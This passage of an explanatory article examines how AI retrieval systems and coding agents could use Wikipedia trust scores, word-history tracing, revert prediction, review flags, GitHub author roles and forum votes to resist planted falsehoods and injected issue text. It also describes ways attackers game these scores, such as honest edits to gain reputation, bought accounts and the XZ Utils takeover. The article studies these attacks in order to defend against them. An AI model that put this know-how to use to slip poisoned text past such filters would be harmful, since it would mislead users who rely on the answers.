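| Editor with reputation 9 changes another paragraph | Add 0.2 × (9 − trust) | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Editor with reputation 6 changes the same paragraph | Add 0.2 × (6 − trust), twice | 3.3 | 6.2 |

The last editor doesn't raise the top author's sentence because its trust is already above 6.

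The newcomer's sentence reaches a trust score of 3.3 although nobody has checked it. It would still stand out, because 90% of the text in Adler and colleagues' test scored above 7.6. But seven more edits to other paragraphs by editors with reputation 9 would raise its score above 7.6. The volunteer who corrected only a spelling error in the false Seigenthaler biography would have raised the trust scores of the surrounding claims in the same way.

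Adler and colleagues also designed a version that resists manipulation. For each word, the program records the last three people who raised its trust and blocks further increases from them until others have raised it. Nobody can raise a word's trust above their own reputation, so a group of new accounts can't raise it much. If a vandal deletes a passage and somebody restores it, the passage gets its old trust back.

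These protections depend on a high reputation taking a long time to earn, and the paper leaves ensuring this to separate work. The 2007 formula doesn't seem to ensure it. A newcomer who adds 100 useful words gains about 1,240 points as soon as one top editor leaves them in place, which is already 7.1 on the logarithmic scale from 0 to 10 that Adler and de Alfaro use to compare authors. With those constants, an attacker might be able to earn a high reputation by adding just one honest paragraph to a busy article.

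### What the trust values predicted

Adler and colleagues tested the trust values on 1,000 articles. Words in the lower half of the trust scale made up 3.4% of the text but 66% of the text that editors deleted in the next revision, with deletions by vandals given less weight. A third of the low-trust words were deleted in the next revision, compared with 1.9% of all words. So a retrieval system that dropped the low-trust words would have lost little text and avoided most of what editors were about to remove.

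The result may not hold for obscure articles, since every article in the test had at least 200 revisions. On a page with five revisions, few editors have had a chance to raise the trust rating of anyone's text, so the system would also discard many accurate sentences.

In their test, Adler and colleagues measured whether text lasted, not whether it was true, because truth is hard to define and takes a lot of work to check by hand. The article on the imaginary Bicholim conflict could have been rated highly trustworthy during its years online, and the test would have counted that as a correct prediction.

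They also tried giving every author the same reputation, so that trust depended only on how many revisions a word had survived. At a trust level of 4, the share of flagged text that editors deleted next fell from 33% to 17.5%. Using author reputation therefore roughly halves the number of words a filter discards for each one that editors would have removed. It also makes trust values harder to manipulate, because an attacker could otherwise make text look well reviewed by editing the page repeatedly.

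### Tracing each word to its first revision

WikiWho, a later program, traces the history of each word without scoring it. In *TokTrack*, Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) used WikiWho to find the revision that introduced each word in the English Wikipedia and every revision that removed or restored it. Processing 13.5 billion words and symbols from 5.3 million articles took about 25 days on one 20-core server.

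To identify who wrote the text of an article, WikiWho splits each revision into paragraphs and sentences and looks for identical ones in the article's earlier revisions. It compares individual words only where it finds no match. If it compared each revision only with the previous one, an editor who restored an article after a vandal blanked it would appear to have written everything.

Flöck and colleagues report that WikiWho identified the original author correctly for 95% of words, while WikiTrust did so for about 50% in a small sample. Some of the researchers had developed WikiWho, and the team knew of no other group that had compared the methods. If the WikiTrust figure is typical, WikiTrust based the initial trust scores of many words on the wrong author's reputation.

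A retrieval system could use this history to detect that a sentence in a ten-year-old article is one day old. It should date the sentence by its newest word, because an attacker may only need to change one. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who changed the Danish prime minister's name from Fogh to Fjogh, which resembles the Danish word for a fool. The other words were old, so averaging the age of all the words would have hidden the change. But correcting a spelling also makes an old sentence look new, as does moving a paragraph from another article, since WikiWho doesn't trace text between articles.

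### Predicting which edits will be undone

A new edit has no later history to examine, so Wikipedia's patrollers use programs that immediately estimate whether other editors will revert it. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) presents one such program for 47 languages. It combines a language model's output on the changed text with data about the edit and the editor.

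The researchers trained the model on edits from the first half of 2022 and tested it on the following week. They compared it with ORES, the service Wikipedia was using, and with a simple rule that flags every edit by someone who isn't logged in. In the table, AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen reverted edit a higher score than an unreverted one, so guessing would score 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged edits that editors reverted, with each method set to catch 75% of reverted edits. The last column is the rate at which a method flags logged-out users' edits, divided by the rate for registered users.

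| Method | AUC | Precision | Logged-out users flagged, relative to registered users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all logged-out users | 0.75 | 7% | Not reported |
| ORES | 0.84 | 22% | 20.0 times |
| New model, without data about the editor | 0.84 | 20% | 3.1 times |
| New model, with data about the editor | 0.88 | 28% | 9.5 times |

Editors reverted about 7% of all edits in the test week. At that rate, the best version would flag about 188 of every 1,000 edits, including 53 of the 70 that editors would revert and 135 that they would keep. A patroller can review all 188, but a retrieval system that discarded them automatically would lose about one in seven acceptable edits, many of them corrections or recent facts.

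Editors reverted logged-out users 7.9 times as often as registered users, so a model that flagged both groups at the same rate wouldn't match their decisions. ORES greatly exaggerated this difference, and the new model exaggerates it slightly. The new model's most influential input is still whether the user is logged in. Removing all data about the editor makes the model much less likely to flag edits by logged-out users but reduces its precision from 28% to 20%.

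Trokhymovych and colleagues didn't measure bias against newly registered users separately. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a paper on vandalism in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, warns that unfair reverts can drive newcomers away and shrink the number of editors over time. A retrieval system doesn't revert edits, so its bias would mainly harm readers, who would wait longer for accurate information from new contributors.

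The model has two larger gaps as a defence against planted falsehoods. The researchers left out edits that create new pages, so the model doesn't cover hoax articles. It also learned from reverts, so false sentences that editors overlooked counted as good edits in its training. The researchers illustrate the model with an insult about the reader's "ugly face", which a language model can easily recognise, but the wording of the broadband recommendation offers no such clue.

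### Reviewed revisions on the German Wikipedia

Since 2008, the German Wikipedia has normally shown visitors who aren't logged in the latest revision that an experienced editor has marked as reviewed. Edits by experienced editors usually count as reviewed immediately, while newcomers' edits wait for approval. The English Wikipedia has a similar procedure called pending changes, but applies it only to selected articles.

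A program that fetches the displayed German page without logging in gets the reviewed revision. If it requests the article's source through the API, it normally gets the newest revision and has to look up which one the editors last reviewed. A developer could lose the protection of review by switching to the source, which is the more convenient format.

Reviewers look for obvious vandalism and don't have to confirm facts, so a plausible false sentence may pass. An attacker can also earn reviewing rights by making enough acceptable edits over enough time. Review is most useful against crude vandalism and against edits timed for a crawler's visit, because the page the crawler collects doesn't include unreviewed edits.

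### Signals for AI companies

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, offers AI companies "credibility signals" to help them decide what to use from Wikipedia. In June 2024, the service announced on its home page, *Enterprise-grade APIs for Search Engines, LLMs, Deep Learning & more*, that it was adding more data about every edit and a "Probability of Revert". Its project page also lists maintenance tags, which editors use to mark problems in an article, and a field that identifies breaking news. According to that page, the service has withdrawn the ORES scores from its API and is replacing them with a revert-risk score.

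A retrieval system could combine these signals. It might normally ignore edits that are likely to be reverted, but show a breaking-news edit with a warning that it is recent. A maintenance tag may cover a whole article, so it is less useful for judging a single sentence.

Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have joined Amazon, Google and Meta as partners of the service, according to Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026). Their access doesn't show that they use the signals to filter what their AI systems read.

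The evaluations of WikiTrust, WikiWho and the revert-risk model measure how well a program predicts editors' decisions or identifies a word's author. They don't test whether an AI search system gives fewer false answers when it uses the results. Researchers could test that by replaying the edit histories of articles with known hoaxes. At each date, they would ask an AI system the same questions with and without a filter based on these results, then count the false and outdated answers.

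### Waiting before accepting new text

A system could also accept only text that has survived for a set time. Flöck and colleagues use 48 hours to separate lasting text from short-lived text, because editors seldom delete words after that.

If a false sentence stays up for *L* hours and the system waits *D* hours, the system can use the sentence for *L* − *D* hours, or never if *L* is no more than *D*. With a 48-hour wait, a sentence that editors remove after ten minutes never reaches the AI system, however well the attacker timed it. A sentence that lasts 30 days is available for 28, and one that lasts a year for 363. Waiting therefore stops most planted text but barely reduces the total time that falsehoods are available, because a few long-lived hoaxes account for most of it.

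The system has to find the sentences that stayed on the page throughout the past 48 hours, which requires a program like WikiWho. If it simply used the page as it stood 48 hours ago, it could receive a vandalised version.

Waiting also delays accurate text. For two days, the system would miss a politician's death, a product recall or a company's new telephone number. If the delay applied to deletions too, the system would keep repeating a falsehood for two days after an editor removed it. Accepting deletions immediately avoids this, but lets a vandal remove a true warning from the system's answers by deleting it from the page. WikiTrust offers a compromise, in which a deletion by an editor with the highest reputation halves the deleted text's trust, while a deletion by someone with no reputation leaves it unchanged.

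Adler and colleagues point out that no single waiting time suits every page. A short wait lets text on a neglected page gain trust with almost no review, while a long one delays text on busy pages about current events.

The system could instead require a minimum number of views. At 10,000 views a day, an article reaches 1,000 views in under two and a half hours. At three a day, which was the median for Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week, it takes about 11 months. This adjusts the wait to the size of the audience, but most readers don't check what they read, and an attacker can load the page repeatedly with a script. Two dozen known hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each, so even a much higher requirement wouldn't have excluded them all.

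### Acting only on maintainers' text on GitHub

A programmer's agent often has to deal with an issue that someone opened a few minutes ago, so waiting is impractical. It can instead check the author's relationship to the project, which GitHub's API gives in the `author_association` field.

The values in this field don't always match permissions. "Member" means the author belongs to the organisation that owns the project, but a large company may have thousands of members who can't change that project's code. An agent's software should therefore check whether the author has permission to change the code, as GitHub's lockdown mode does.

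Developers also have to distinguish between who can start an agent and whose text it reads. Anthropic's software for running Claude on GitHub normally responds only to people who can change the project's code. Cline's developers had opened their issue-sorting system to everyone, so a stranger could start it. Even with the restriction in place, if a maintainer asks an agent to fix the problem in an outsider's issue, the request passes the check and the agent reads the outsider's text.

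A maintainer could read the issue first and approve it with a label. The outsider can still edit the issue afterwards, so the approval should apply only to the version the maintainer read. The agent's software could save a copy of that version and use it, or cancel the approval if the text changes.

### Account age and votes on forums

Reddit's API provides the age and karma of each account and the score of each comment. A retrieval system could use these to exclude comments by accounts less than a month old, or to prefer comments with many votes. However, the owner of an old account isn't necessarily an expert, and people may vote for a comment because it is funny. A filter based on votes would also remove an accurate comment about a rare problem if nobody had voted on it.

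Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, gives its users more specific ways to judge a post. They vote on answers, and the person who asked the question can mark one as accepted. Users earn reputation mainly from votes on their posts, and those with little reputation need approval before they can edit other people's answers. A high score is fairly good evidence that programmers found an answer useful, but it may date from years ago, when people used different software.

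On Stack Exchange and Reddit, votes apply to a post, not to a particular version of it. Someone can write a helpful answer, collect votes and then add a recommendation for a fake service, and the post keeps its score. Stack Exchange publishes earlier versions of its posts, so a system could discard text that the author added after most of the votes were cast. Reddit doesn't make earlier wording public, so a system would need its own saved copies to do the same.

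### Earning, buying and stealing a reputation

Any author-based score can fail if the attacker does honest work first. Zhemao, who spent a decade adding invented Russian history to the Chinese Wikipedia, had the kind of record that WikiTrust rewards, because her text survived. Once she was an established editor, her new fabrications would have started with a high trust value.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use, shows the same problem among maintainers. An account named Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, while other accounts pressed the original maintainer to hand over some of the work. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases, and two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given attackers control of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating why some logins had become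 slower.

An agent restricted to maintainers' text would have accepted anything Jia Tan wrote. Checking the project's public revisions wouldn't have exposed the whole attack, because part of it was only in the packaged release files.

Other attackers buy or steal a reputation instead of building one. The marketing vendor that Liu and colleagues hired already had accounts with long histories, so a minimum account age wouldn't have stopped its posts. An attacker who steals a maintainer's login immediately gets the maintainer's reputation. Companies also sell GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. An agent that chooses a software package by its stars may choose one whose owner bought them.

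Supporters of reputation systems can reply that a score is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if it doesn't guarantee truth. If a trusted account takes effort *C* to build and can be used to plant *k* falsehoods before moderators ban it, each falsehood takes *C*/*k* effort. Scores raise *C*, but if moderators are slow, *k* may be large enough that each falsehood still takes little effort. Zhemao, for example, built one reputation and used it for more than 200 articles.

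The time or money an attacker needs to get a trusted account also varies widely between platforms. Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before releasing the backdoor, while the vendor in Liu and colleagues' study charged about $1.08 for each post from an established account. A retrieval system should therefore give account history little weight on platforms where attackers can rent it cheaply.
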